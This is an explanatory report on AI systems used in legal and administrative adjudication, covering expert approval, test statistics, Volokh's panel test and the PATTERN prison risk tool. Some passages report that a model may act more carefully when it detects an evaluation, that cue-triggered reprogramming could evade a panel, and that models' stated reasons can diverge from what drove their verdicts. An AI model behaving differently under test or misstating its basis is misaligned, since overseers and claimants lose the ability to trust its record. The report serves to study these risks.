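# Reliability and accountability of AI systems in adjudication after expert approval

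## What is an AI adjudicator, and how do experts approve one?

Adjudication means deciding a particular case by applying rules to facts. Judges, benefit officers, immigration officials and parole boards do this, as do arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom the parties to a dispute agree to obey. An AI adjudicator is an AI system that does some or all of this work. It may score a person, recommend a result, draft a decision or make the decision itself. Before using such a system on real cases, a court or agency usually asks qualified people whether it is good enough for a stated task. If they judge that it is, they have given expert approval, and the court or agency may then rely on that approval for years.

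Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury claims a disability benefit, which the law grants to anyone who cannot stand for more than thirty minutes. Her doctor wrote that she can stand for at most twenty minutes, but she wrote "a bit over half an hour on a good day" on the claim form. Someone has to decide how long she can stand and then apply the rule.

### Four roles

A scoring system would give the officer a number, perhaps the estimated probability that the worker's claim contains a false statement, and the officer would decide how to use it. The best-known real examples come from American criminal courts, where judges in many places receive scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider scores from one such tool, COMPAS, but not to base a sentence on them. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari,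 Narang and Chien, 2025), which compares courts in Brazil, China and the United States, traces part of the American courts' caution about AI to early experience with risk scores.

A recommending system would propose a result, such as granting the claim. China's courts have had one, the Same Type Case Reference system, since 2015. A judge uploads a complaint or a hearing record, and the software retrieves comparable past cases and can suggest an outcome or calculate the expected sentence. The judge's freedom to disagree depends on the consequences of doing so, and a recommendation that is hard to refuse is close to a decision. FaXin, a large legal model that China's Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024, issues an alert for supervisory review whenever a ruling departs from its recommendation, and Ferrari and colleagues report that records of these alerts count in the judge's performance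 review.

A drafting system would write the letter to the worker, including the reasons, for an officer to edit and sign. The state court of Rio de Janeiro built ASSIS to write drafts for judges, who request them from within the case management system. The software composes each draft from the case file and existing case law. Judges in Kazakhstan use what the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2026) calls "robotic systems" to prepare rulings in routine, uncontested matters such as child support, and review the drafts before signing. The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) offer an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes. It is also a drafting system, since a human arbitrator revises and issues the award.

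A deciding system would grant or refuse the claim without a person adopting the result. Such systems are rare. The clearest documented case is Estonia's procedure for money claims of up to EUR 8,000, which is only partly automatic. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), software issues payment orders from the information the parties supply, and these orders have the force of judgments, but people still settle jurisdiction and make sure the documents reach the parties. The procedure involves nothing like weighing a doctor's letter against a claim form.

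Estonia is also the source of the most famous "robot judge", but reports about it went further than actual practice. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) reported that the Ministry of Justice had asked the country's chief data officer to design an AI judge for small claims. *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, a later presentation by Lauri, an adviser in the courts division, lists translation, transcription and anonymisation among current uses, and first drafts of judgments as part of the next step. In Hangzhou, in eastern China, a system named Xiao Zhi reportedly decides some e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes, and one publicised case took under thirty minutes. Ferrari and colleagues could not establish how many Chinese decisions rely on AI, or whether litigants may object to it. By contrast, a Brazilian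 resolution of 2025 forbids judges to use generative AI to determine outcomes, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued for England and Wales in October 2026, allows AI only to support judicial decisions.

The roles can overlap, because a busy officer may sign every draft or refuse everyone with a high score. Canada's federal rules account for this by covering systems that automate an administrative decision either fully or in part, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

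### Forms of expert approval

In a blind panel test, experts grade decisions from the AI system and from human adjudicators without knowing which is which. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposed a test of this kind for AI judges. A benefit agency could run one by giving a hundred closed files to the system and to a group of its own officers, removing all signs of authorship, and asking senior tribunal members to mark the results. Blind grading keeps out prejudice for or against machines, and it provides a human baseline. But the graders see only finished decisions on selected files, so they learn nothing about data security or about kinds of claim missing from the selection. The graders also cannot tell whether the system would have given the same answer on another day, unless the organisers submit the same file twice.

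Peer review of technical documents examines how a system was built. Canadian departments first fill in a questionnaire that assigns each project an impact level from 1 to 4, and projects at level 2 or above need peer review before launch. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, one expert is enough at levels 2 and 3, while level 4 requires at least two, who write independent reports. Reviewers normally need five years of relevant experience and must disclose any part they had in the design. They spend perhaps one to three months reviewing the origin of the data, the model's performance figures, the tests for bias, the audit trails and the routes of appeal. They can catch problems that a panel of graders would miss, such as training data with almost no claims from people with back injuries. They do not have to run the system. The guide has them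 assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", and they get access to the model itself "where possible". A favourable review may therefore rest on accuracy figures that the department or its supplier produced.

Some systems are tested by specialists who handle the relevant kind of case professionally. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* describes how construction lawyers and arbitrators gave continuous feedback on the AAA-ICDR system over repeated rounds of testing. Specialists are good at spotting answers that read well but contain mistakes no competent practitioner would make. They are less reliable as a final check, because by the last round the system's makers have used their comments to adjust it to satisfy them, and because they know throughout that a machine wrote what they are reading. Their approval is also weak evidence of how the system will perform in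 cases outside their specialty.

A steering group decides whether an AI tool can be used at all. In England and Wales, a central group under the lead judge for AI assesses legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new tool or new use can proceed (Scottish Legal News, *England*, October 2026). Such a group can reject an accurate system because it would send confidential files abroad, a risk that a panel test cannot detect. To judge accuracy, though, the group depends on measurements made by others, such as the English judiciary's pilots, which tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*).

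"Expert-approved" can thus mean that a panel of specialists marked the system's decisions blind, or that one qualified person read its paperwork.

### Reliability, validity and accountability

Reliability means getting the same result each time on the same case. Suppose an agency runs the warehouse worker's file through an AI adjudicator ten times, and it grants the benefit in eight runs and refuses it in two. At that rate, two independent runs would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the law allows only one right answer, at least two of the ten results are wrong, whichever answer is right.

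Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, have given inconsistent answers to legal questions. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, cites a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same models, given the same facts and law, often reached different conclusions on hard legal questions. Carissa Chen put 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. At an event reported by Harvard Law School, Chen said that the answers were inconsistent over time and that irrelevant text could change them. In Chen's example, a remark that red is the best colour in the world affected a model's answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable. The worker's equivalent would be a refusal caused by an irrelevant sentence in her covering letter.

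Validity, unlike reliability, means that the result is right for the purpose. A system that refused every handwritten claim would be perfectly reliable but would not identify who cannot stand for thirty minutes. Validity is also harder to establish, because doing so requires some view of the right answer.

One way round that difficulty is to look for influences that should not matter much. Suttle and the computer scientist David Lillis used the facts and issues of real appeals from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States on which the judges had split. Four language models of varying quality wrote the arguments for each side, and 20 models or model set-ups acted as judges. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random and repeated the procedure 24,000 times, so an advocate's success could not come from having the better case. In a typical pairing, the stronger advocate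 won between 58% and 71% of the time. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time, depending on the judge model. The warehouse worker's benefit would therefore depend partly on who wrote her submission. Suttle points out that nobody knows whether human judges are any harder to sway, and that other kinds of case might give different results. Argument presumably has the most influence in cases that divide appeal judges.

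Accountability is a duty to explain and justify decisions to someone who can impose consequences or order a remedy. If an officer refuses the worker's claim, the officer owes her reasons, and a tribunal can overturn the refusal and order the agency to pay. Software cannot have duties, so this one must fall on a person or an institution. Under the English statement, the judge "remains fully accountable" for any AI output used in judicial work.

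The value of such a sentence depends on the consequences attached to it. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) reported a ruling that judicial immunity, the rule that shields judges from lawsuits over their judicial acts, covered a judge accused of leaving an order entirely to AI. A litigant in that position can still appeal and file a complaint about the judge's conduct. A system can be strong on some of these three properties and weak on others, so a reliable and valid one may still leave the worker with nobody to complain to.

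### Approval and the appointment of a judge

Approving an AI system once and then using it for years is much like how societies treat judges. A commission or a government vets candidates before appointment and usually does not vet them again. After that, the safeguards are appeal, discipline and published reasons. An approved AI system can have equivalents of all three, with the agency or the supplier facing the discipline. Volokh compares giving an AI the power to decide cases with promoting a magistrate judge, a junior federal judge, to the district bench, and would also expect the AI to give reasons.

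The parallel with judicial appointment is fair, and it answers the objection that no approval can guarantee good decisions for years ahead, since no appointment can either. But the parallel is weaker in three respects.

An AI adjudicator can decide far more cases than a judge. A judge who decides 500 cases a year and gets one in twenty wrong makes 25 wrong decisions. A system with the same error rate that decides 50,000 cases makes 2,500, all under a single approval.

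An AI adjudicator also repeats its errors across claims. Suppose that 1,000 claims a year raise the warehouse worker's problem, a doctor's letter that contradicts the form, and that a hundred officers share them equally. If five officers misunderstand the rule, they get about 50 claims wrong, and the mistake is visible because their colleagues decide the same point differently. If one AI system decides all 1,000 claims and has a one-in-twenty chance of having the rule wrong, the expected number of errors is still 50. But the actual number will be close to zero or close to 1,000, and there will be no colleagues' decisions to reveal the mistake.

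AlgorithmWatch's *All Rise For the Honorable AI* describes a claims-processing algorithm in Poland's electronic courts that repeatedly misses the same problem. It does not detect when one company files many similar claims, even when all the documents have the same handwriting. A clerk might have become suspicious after several such files. Once someone finds an error like this, the agency can search for every case with the same pattern and reopen them together.

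The last difference is that an AI system can be replaced without notice. Judges change too, but slowly, and the parties can see when a new one takes over. An AI product can keep its name while its supplier swaps the model or the agency edits its instructions, reference material or settings. Any of these changes produces a new version that the experts have never examined. Chen warned that the same commercial model might answer the same question differently within a few months. Canadian peer reviewers must record the date and model version in their report, so that a reader can at least tell what they examined. If the warehouse worker appeals in spring against a refusal from the previous autumn, the version used in her case may be gone, and nobody can run her file through it again unless the agency kept a copy.

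## What does passing an expert panel's test show?

A panel test shows how a system handled some closed files, but the agency wants to know how it will handle the next 50,000. Volokh gives the fullest argument for inferring future performance from the test. He offered it in 2019 as a thought experiment about software that might never exist, and much of his article defends the idea that passing should be enough.

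### Volokh's test

Volokh calls the expert panel's test the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in an American folk song who raced a steam drill. Its premise is that people should judge a program by its output and ignore its method. A program that diagnoses illness reliably is a good diagnostician, whether or not anyone would call it intelligent. By the same reasoning, a program that writes good enough opinions is a good enough judge, whether or not it understands the law.

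In the benefit agency, the AI adjudicator and, say, ten average officers would each decide the same ten claims and write reasons. Ten experts would then grade the 110 decisions blind. The AI passes if it does at least as well as the average officer. It does not have to beat the best one, because the agency could not staff all its offices with officers that good. The standard is higher for more senior jobs, so an AI candidate for a supreme court would compete with experienced appellate judges.

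On questions of law, and of how the law applies to given facts, each expert grades an opinion by whether it persuaded them that the result is right. Volokh prefers this to a list of correct answers because lawyers disagree about correctness, and a single lawyer may find several answers defensible. For fact-finding, he proposes grading against the known truth. Contestants would watch recorded testimony from witnesses who are lying, truthful or mistaken. The organisers would know what happened, either because conclusive evidence emerged later or because they had held some evidence back.

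The warehouse worker's claim needs both kinds of grading because it raises a question of law and a question of fact. The legal question is whether someone who can stand for half an hour "on a good day" counts as unable to stand that long. A panel could grade the answer by how persuasive it is. The factual question is how long she can stand. The agency could use her file to test fact-finding only if something, such as a later clinical assessment, had established the answer.

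### The AI Promotion

Volokh imagines a court giving the software more responsibility in stages. At first it works as a staff attorney, drafting an opinion for whatever result the judge has chosen. Later it writes the best opinion it can for every possible result, estimates which would be most persuasive, and recommends that one. If judges almost never have to revise its drafts, and its opinions persuade a panel at least as often as human judges' opinions do, the court lets it decide cases.

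He calls this last step the AI Promotion and compares it to a law firm making an associate a partner. The firm stops checking each piece of work and relies on an overall assessment of the lawyer, a move from "retail" to "wholesale" evaluation. His main reason is that a human judge who reviews the software's drafts can bring back prejudices the software lacks, such as favoring a lawyer who is a friend. He would try it first in arbitration, where the parties can consent. For example, a consumer group and a business group might agree beforehand on a set of test cases and the results they would accept.

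The promotion removes the officers' review, a safeguard that helped to produce the good record. Suppose officers correct only 2% of a system's drafts. In a caseload of 50,000 a year, that is 1,000 decisions that nobody would correct after the promotion. Volokh's proposal for AI-written legal briefs offers a partial remedy. He suggests continuing to compare unedited output with human-edited output, and dropping the editing only when blind graders see no material difference. The comparison would have to be large, because at a 2% correction rate, a random sample of ten drafts would include none that needed correction about 82% of the time.

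Passing an expert panel's test shows that an AI system will be reliable as an adjudicator only if four assumptions hold. The test cases must resemble the cases it will later decide, the opinions that persuade the panel must be correct, the panel must apply the right standards, and the system must behave in use as it did in the test.

### How much a clean result rules out

Even if all four premises hold, the result may be partly due to luck. If a system makes serious errors in a share *p* of all cases, the probability that ten randomly drawn cases contain none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. At an error rate of 26%, that probability is about 5%, so ten cases without a serious error let the agency rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above roughly 26%. For *n* cases without a serious error, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

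| Random test cases, none with a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors that the bound allows in 50,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | about 12,900 |
| 100 | 2.95% | about 1,480 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 50 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But an agency that approves a system after the panel finds no serious errors in 100 cases has not ruled out nearly 1,500 in a caseload of 50,000. If the panel finds one serious error in the 100 cases, the upper limit rises to about 4.7%, or about 2,300 cases in that caseload.

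Having ten graders makes the mark on each file more trustworthy, but they are still marking only ten files. The ten officers' results help show how hard the files were, but comparing the system with them is also noisy. If officers made a serious error in 5% of claims and the system in 15%, the system would still have about a 20% chance of deciding ten claims without one, and a typical officer would have about a 40% chance of making at least one. The system could therefore score better despite being the worse adjudicator.

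Volokh uses ten as an illustration, so none of this refutes him. He also points out that many users can share the cost of one test. Still, lowering the bound to 50 errors takes about 3,000 decisions without an error, and experts have to read all of them.

### Do the test cases resemble later cases?

The arithmetic works only if the test files are a random sample of the claims that the system will later decide. Organisers have good reasons to choose differently, because they need complete, legible files and, for fact-finding, files in which somebody knows the truth. Volokh concedes that such files are not typical, since in many disputes nobody learns what happened. He argues that if the AI matches people on the cases that can be checked, there is no reason to trust it less than people on the others.

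That reply is convincing if software and people tend to fail in the same places. Volokh's own discussion of faults gives a reason to doubt that they do. He says that human judges' errors are at least familiar, whereas an odd phrase might sharply change an AI judge's decision, and nobody knows how likely that is. We have long experience of officers, so we can infer that one who handles ten tidy files well can probably cope with an untidy one. We lack that experience with a new system, so somebody has to check whether it can.

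*Beyond Expert Benchmarks* (2026) took legal test questions written in expert language and rewrote them twice, first as a calm layperson might phrase them, then as a distressed one might. The effect on three leading models varied by area of law and by model, and one model was hardly affected. An agency cannot tell from an expert-written test whether such rewording would affect the model it has bought. Lay claimants do not write like experts, and some will be frightened when they fill in the form.

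Real case files can also contain misleading legal material. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) added such material to questions that models could otherwise answer. GPT-OSS 120B, a large reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, scored 43.1% on an index of how well models hold on to what they already know when given this material. The smaller Llama 3.1 scored 78.2%. The researchers suspect that reasoning models are better at building on whatever a file contains than at doubting it. If so, a panel test on files without misleading material might favour the system that copes worst with a confident but wrong submission from one side's lawyer.

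Suttle and Lillis's experiments with stronger and weaker advocates showed that the quality of argument matters too. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models were harder to sway, apparently because they formed their own views of the legal question. This is encouraging, but the study did not assess whether those views were any good.

Random selection solves most of these problems, but it can miss rare kinds of claim. Suppose one claim in 500 involves an unusual illness that the system always mishandles. A random sample of 100 files has an 82% chance of containing no such claim, while a caseload of 50,000 would contain about 100. The organisers would have to add rare cases on purpose and report the results for those cases separately.

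Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that institutions should rely on a system only within the scope of its evidence. They give the example of software that detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Good results against eye specialists' labels support using it for that task, but the claim that it can guide treatment in a particular clinic needs separate evidence. On this view, a pass on back injury claims would let the agency use the system only for those claims.

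### Is a persuasive opinion a correct one?

Volokh devotes a section to the distrust of persuasion, which he calls "persuasion anxiety". The panel would include retired judges, who have spent decades resisting trained persuaders. The graders would have to agree with the opinion, not just call it persuasive, as lawyers often do with arguments that leave them unpersuaded. If they agree, they have by definition concluded that the result is correct, and Volokh suggests that we can't "reasonably ask" more of an opinion drafter.

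One could require the opinions to be right, but experts sometimes agree with an opinion until they learn what it left out, and a grader who reads ten opinions in an afternoon may never learn it. The design that Volokh describes makes this problem worse because his AI judge picks the result for which it can write the most persuasive opinion. Such a program will avoid the bad arguments that graders notice, but nothing in this selection method excludes the ones they miss. If the panel overlooks half of all serious errors, finding none in 100 cases bounds the true error rate at about 5.9% rather than 3%. That would allow up to nearly 3,000 cases with serious errors in 50,000.

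Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, wants proof of accuracy instead. He proposes, among other tests, checking whether an AI judge matches appeal judges' decisions better than the lower judges whose rulings are under appeal. Another way to test accuracy is to build cases with only one right answer. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) did this with a question about which place's law governs an accident, and compared language models with human judges. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every decision, and six other models did so in 50% to 92% of theirs. The judges did better than the two models that scored 50% and worse than the rest.

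When the rule and the facts were clear, the best models of a year ago outperformed judges, and the agency could have learned this without asking anyone what they found persuasive. One possible explanation in the paper for the weaker models' mistakes is that they tend to apply the law of the place where both parties live, regardless of the governing doctrine. An opinion that did so could still read very sensibly. But no one can write an answer key for questions such as whether somebody acted reasonably, so this method doesn't extend to them, and Volokh's case for persuasion is strongest there.

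Another difficulty is that an AI judge's explanation may have little to do with how the software reached its result. Volokh accepts this but does not mind, since people also react first and find reasons later. Models do produce reasons that look right. In Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), a GPT model mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for judges. However, *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested whether models' verdicts depended on the legal authorities they named, and found a gap between naming an authority and depending on it in every open model it examined.

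A gap between the system's stated reason and the actual basis for its decision may not harm the party to a single case, since a correct refusal is correct whatever produced it, but it makes the next case harder to predict. A grader who reads that the doctor's letter outweighed the form will expect the system to give doctors' letters more weight than forms. If the outcome actually depended on something else in the file, the stated reason doesn't help the grader predict how the system will decide the other 999 claims that raise the same conflict.

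### Are the panel's standards the right ones?

Some judges read a statute by its text and others by its purpose, and a panel drawn from one group will prefer an AI adjudicator that writes as its members do. Volokh accepts this and expects different programs for different judicial philosophies, with politicians or voters choosing the panel much as they choose judges now. This is a coherent answer for a supreme court, but it suits a benefit agency less well because claimants are entitled to one rule. The same system might pass before one group of tribunal members and fail before another that takes a stricter view of "cannot stand".

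Judges who develop the law also have to predict what a new rule will do. Volokh admits that a panel's approval of such predictions may simply reflect the graders' own poor foresight, but he argues that the test is still the best measure available, whether or not it is a great one. That is a fair reason to use the test to choose between candidates, but not a reason to expect the winner's predictions to come true.

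Experts are sometimes the wrong people to ask, because American judges often give a word in a contract the meaning that ordinary speakers would give it. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models against that standard, using 138 insurance scenarios on which an earlier study had collected the views of more than 1,300 people. In one, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favored coverage. At its best, with the researchers calibrating its answers against the human data, GPT-4 predicted the majority view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for answering "covered" every time.

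Whether 83% is good enough depends on what it is compared with. Purushothama and colleagues regard a tool that is wrong in one case out of six as useless for the purpose. But *Traditional and Computational Canons*, by Eric Martínez, found that leading models predicted how people read legal texts about as well as judges who relied on dictionaries and the traditional rules of interpretation. Such a model would pass a test that required only the accuracy of the average judge, because the average judge also misreads ordinary speakers fairly often. An agency that wants to know the ordinary meaning of a text could do better by running a survey.

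A system's answers can also be close to people's on average and still favour one side. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked models and people 25 questions about what is reasonable in legal situations. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they varied less and appeared to favour governments and corporations. On 19 of the questions, the models' answers were shifted from people's by a statistically significant amount, and on four the shift was extreme. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings. In a benefit agency, the government is a party to every case. A slight bias in its favour would be invisible in any one decision, and a panel of former officials might share it. Mukundan and colleagues note more generally that several measures can agree because they share the same institutional bias.

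Even when performance can be measured, people may disagree about the standard. Professional baseball's top minor league already uses an automated umpire to judge whether pitches pass through the strike zone. Hasday reports that everyone, including its critics, accepts that it is more accurate than human umpires, who get about 8% of these calls wrong. But under the written rule, a pitch that barely clips the bottom of the zone is arguably a strike, while human umpires usually call it a ball, as players expect. Many players would therefore think some calls were wrong even if the automated umpire followed the rule book perfectly.

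### Will the system behave in use as it did in the test?

Volokh himself notes that a court's software could pass even if hackers had reprogrammed it to vote as they wish, but only when certain cues appear in a case. A panel would notice only if its test files happened to contain those cues. He suggests auditing the code, publishing it, and letting anyone run test cases, although open access would also help litigants look for faults to exploit. He admits that audits may achieve little, because successful designs will probably rely on machine learning, which produces systems that people cannot easily read.

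Even without sabotage, a model's answer can depend on how the question is worded. Purushothama and colleagues asked about each of their 138 scenarios in nine ways, without changing the facts or the contract. They asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", then swapped the order to "no or yes", asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, added a "not", or offered options A and B in either order. Of the 2,070 pairings of 15 models with 138 scenarios, only nine produced the same answer to all nine versions. GPT-4 was the most consistent. It accounted for five of those nine pairings, and gave the same answer to at least eight versions for 68 of the 138 scenarios. Three models gave the same answer to every scenario in the plain yes-or-no version, regardless of the facts.

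Some of these questions would confuse people too, such as whether one disagrees with the statement that John is not covered. But when the researchers left out the four most disruptive wordings, the models were still unanimous in only 33% of cases. The choice of models is a bigger limitation, because most were small or lightly trained, and they included GPT-2, from 2019. The researchers picked them to test a claim by some judges and scholars that the sheer volume of text in a model's training makes it a good guide to ordinary usage.

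Newer models are less sensitive to wording, but the problem persists. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, in which GPT-5 with reasoning enabled was relatively robust to changes of wording, although its answers still did not track people's views well. *JudgeSense* (2026) examined 25 models used to grade other models' output, a task closer to the panel's than to the adjudicator's. Rewording the instructions reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop was large enough to matter in practice. Within a single family of models, size did not predict stability.

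*JudgeSense* also compared a model queried directly with the same model inside an agent harness, the software that lets a model carry out tasks in several steps. Inside the harness, the model gave the same answer less often when an identical prompt was repeated. An agency that tests a model through a plain query window and then builds it into a case management system may therefore be using a less consistent system than the one the panel saw. The agency should test the whole installation and run each file through it in several rewordings that don't change its meaning. If the answer on a claim changes between rewordings, the claim should count as a failure, even if the panel liked the version it read.

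Software is easier to test repeatedly than people are. Volokh points out that testers can give a program the same case twice and change only the race or sex of a witness, provided the program retains nothing from the first run. Nobody can do that reliably with a human judge. Volokh would also repeat the main competition every three years, when newer programs become available.

All such tests assume that the program behaves the same way in a test as in its other work. Volokh's procedure blinds the graders but does not keep the program from detecting the test. A language model that can detect an evaluation may work more carefully, or follow its instructions more strictly, than it does in ordinary use. Missing names, a complete set of documents and a two-year-old claim are all clues that a case is part of a panel test. Human candidates also behave well at interviews, but colleagues see them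 at work afterwards and notice the difference.

The agency has to make the test resemble real casework, because adding more test files of the same kind would only bound the system's error rate under test conditions. It can take files from the current queue, with their spelling mistakes and missing pages, and run them through the same software and instructions that its officers use. After approval, it can add unmarked files that experts have already decided to the live queue, and withhold the resulting letters. If the system does noticeably worse on these files than it did in front of the panel, the agency should rely on the live-queue results.

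## How have expert-approved systems performed in use?

An agency learns most about an approved system from its record in use, if someone keeps one. The US Department of Justice keeps such a record for the tool that scores federal prisoners because Congress ordered it to. The American Arbitration Association launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025 and has publicised how much time and money the system saves, but those savings don't show whether its awards are right.

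### PATTERN, the federal prison risk tool

The First Step Act of 2018 lets eligible federal prisoners earn credit toward early release by taking part in approved programmes, and those at lower risk of reoffending earn it faster. To sort prisoners by risk, consultants to the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, built the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, or PATTERN. It is a set of points tables, far simpler than a language model. Prisoners gain or lose points for age, criminal record, misconduct in prison, completed programmes and a few other items, and the total places them at minimum, low, medium or high risk. Men and women each have their own two tables, one for reoffending in general and one for violence.

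A prisoner earns up to ten days of credit for every 30 days of programmes. He earns another five if both tables put him at minimum or low risk and his risk does not rise over two consecutive assessments. Over 300 days of programmes, he can then earn up to 150 days of credit instead of 100.

Before the Bureau of Prisons used PATTERN, the Attorney General consulted the Independent Review Committee, a group of outside specialists that the First Step Act provides for, and the heads of the prison and probation services. The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019) described the result as "a good initial step". The public then commented on the tool, and officials discussed it with the committee in October 2019, according to the department's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020). In January 2020 the department issued a revised version, 1.2, and the bureau began scoring everyone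 in its custody.

A year later, a review of the data and program files behind the tool found discrepancies in how its builders had scored, coded and specified the risk items, including typing errors in the published scoring table. The bureau corrected its forms, but the number of points for each item still came from the faulty data, and the department put off recalculating them until it had consulted the committee and others. Version 1.3, rebuilt on corrected data, took effect in April 2022. By then, the bureau had spent about two years scoring prisoners with points based partly on mistakes. On the current general table for men, 39 points means low risk and 40 means medium, so a prisoner can lose a third of his credits because of one wrong point.

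A person without training in criminology can find a mistyped score, but only by recomputing the scores from the raw data. Canada doesn't require its peer reviewers to rerun a system, so they could miss this kind of error.

#### What the annual reviews measured

The Act also requires the department to review and validate PATTERN every year and publish the results. The fourth report, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. Two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, did the analysis. They defined reoffending as a new arrest, excluding most traffic offences, or a return to federal custody. Within three years, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women had reoffended.

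Their main measure of accuracy is the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a randomly chosen former prisoner who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

| Table | AUC over three years | Reoffended, among people rated medium or high | Rated minimum or low, among people who reoffended |
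|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 0.775 | 68% | 30% |
| Men, violent | 0.770 | 32% | 22% |
| Women, general | 0.776 | 61% | 64% |
| Women, violent | 0.745 | 18% | 76% |

For the violent tables, reoffending means a new arrest for violence. All the scores come from each person's last assessment before release.

PATTERN has continued to rank people well by their risk of reoffending. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for version 1.3 when it was new, and the AUCs for the later group are only slightly lower. Reoffending rates also differ clearly across the four risk categories. Among men, 9.6% of those at minimum risk on the general table reoffended within three years, compared with 31.4% at low, 58.9% at medium and 77.5% at high risk.

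But the AUC does not measure whether the boundaries between categories are in the right place. Adding 20 points to every prisoner's score would move thousands of people into a higher category without changing the AUC. The women's general table has the best AUC of the four, yet 64% of the women who reoffended had a minimum or low rating. The table ranks women well, but its boundary is so high that fewer than one woman in five is rated above low.

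Among men, the general table's errors are more evenly split. About 5,400 men rated medium or high did not reoffend, while about 4,900 rated minimum or low did. On the violent table, roughly two-thirds of the men above the boundary had no new arrest for violence in three years. This doesn't in itself mean the table malfunctioned, since fewer than one in five of all the men had such an arrest and a rating only estimates risk. But the rating determines how fast a prisoner earns release, so men who are rated above the boundary but would not have reoffended earn it more slowly.

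The last score before release is the most accurate, with AUCs of 0.745 to 0.776 across the tables and follow-up periods, compared with 0.709 to 0.748 at the first assessment. Because prisoners earn credits throughout their sentences, the less accurate early scores matter to them too.

#### Accuracy by race and ethnicity

PATTERN's scores predict reoffending in all five racial and ethnic groups that the consultants examined, but the risk at a given score varies by group. In Hester and Labrecque's regression models for the general tables, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women reoffended less often than white people of the same sex and score, so the tool overstates their risk relative to that of white prisoners.

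A table can rank people correctly within each group and mostly correctly overall, and so have a high AUC, while still giving one group scores that are a few points too high.

The consultants found much the same pattern in the data behind version 1.2. The problem was therefore visible before the bureau scored any prisoners, and rebuilding the tool to correct the scoring errors did not fix or worsen it. The Attorney General has since moved the boundaries on the general tables, which reduced the racial impact but did not remove the overprediction. In September 2023, the bureau announced work with the University of California, Berkeley, on counting new convictions instead of new arrests. Arrests depend partly on where the police look, so a tool built on convictions might treat the groups more alike. As of August 2024, the National Institute of Justice could not say when the conviction data would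 be ready.

#### A test of the formula

Even these reviews are not quite a record of PATTERN in use. Everyone in the fourth review had left prison by the end of September 2019, months before the bureau began scoring people with version 1.2. Hester and Labrecque calculated what each person's score would have been from information staff had collected for an older security classification. This is a sound way to test the formula, but it can't show whether staff now enter the right data, or whether completing a course still predicts good behaviour once prisoners take courses to earn points and days off their sentences.

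PATTERN gives points according to whether a prisoner has a high school diploma or its equivalent, is studying for one, or neither. When the consultants developed and tested the table, they counted people on a waiting list as not studying, but the bureau counts them as studying. This known discrepancy may have little effect on any one prisoner's score, but it means the published accuracy is for a slightly different tool from the one the bureau uses.

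Some delay in finding faults is unavoidable when scores predict outcomes over three years. A fault in the scores of people released in 2022 would not show up fully until 2025, and only after someone had assembled the arrest records.

The reviewers' independence also has limits. A government summary calls *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) the tool's first external validation, but two of its three authors are the consultants whom the department hires for the official reviews. They have still published unwelcome results, including the racial differences. But a second team with access to the same records could check choices that the first team has made every year.

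### Pretrial scores and local validation

Many American courts use another points table, the Public Safety Assessment, when deciding whether to hold an arrested person until trial. It uses the person's age, current charge and record to estimate the chance that they will miss a court date or be arrested again. The developers used records from many places, so a county that adopts the tool has to check whether the scores work for its own defendants. It can calculate an AUC, as the PATTERN consultants did, and compare it with the original figure, though the comparison is more difficult than it seems.

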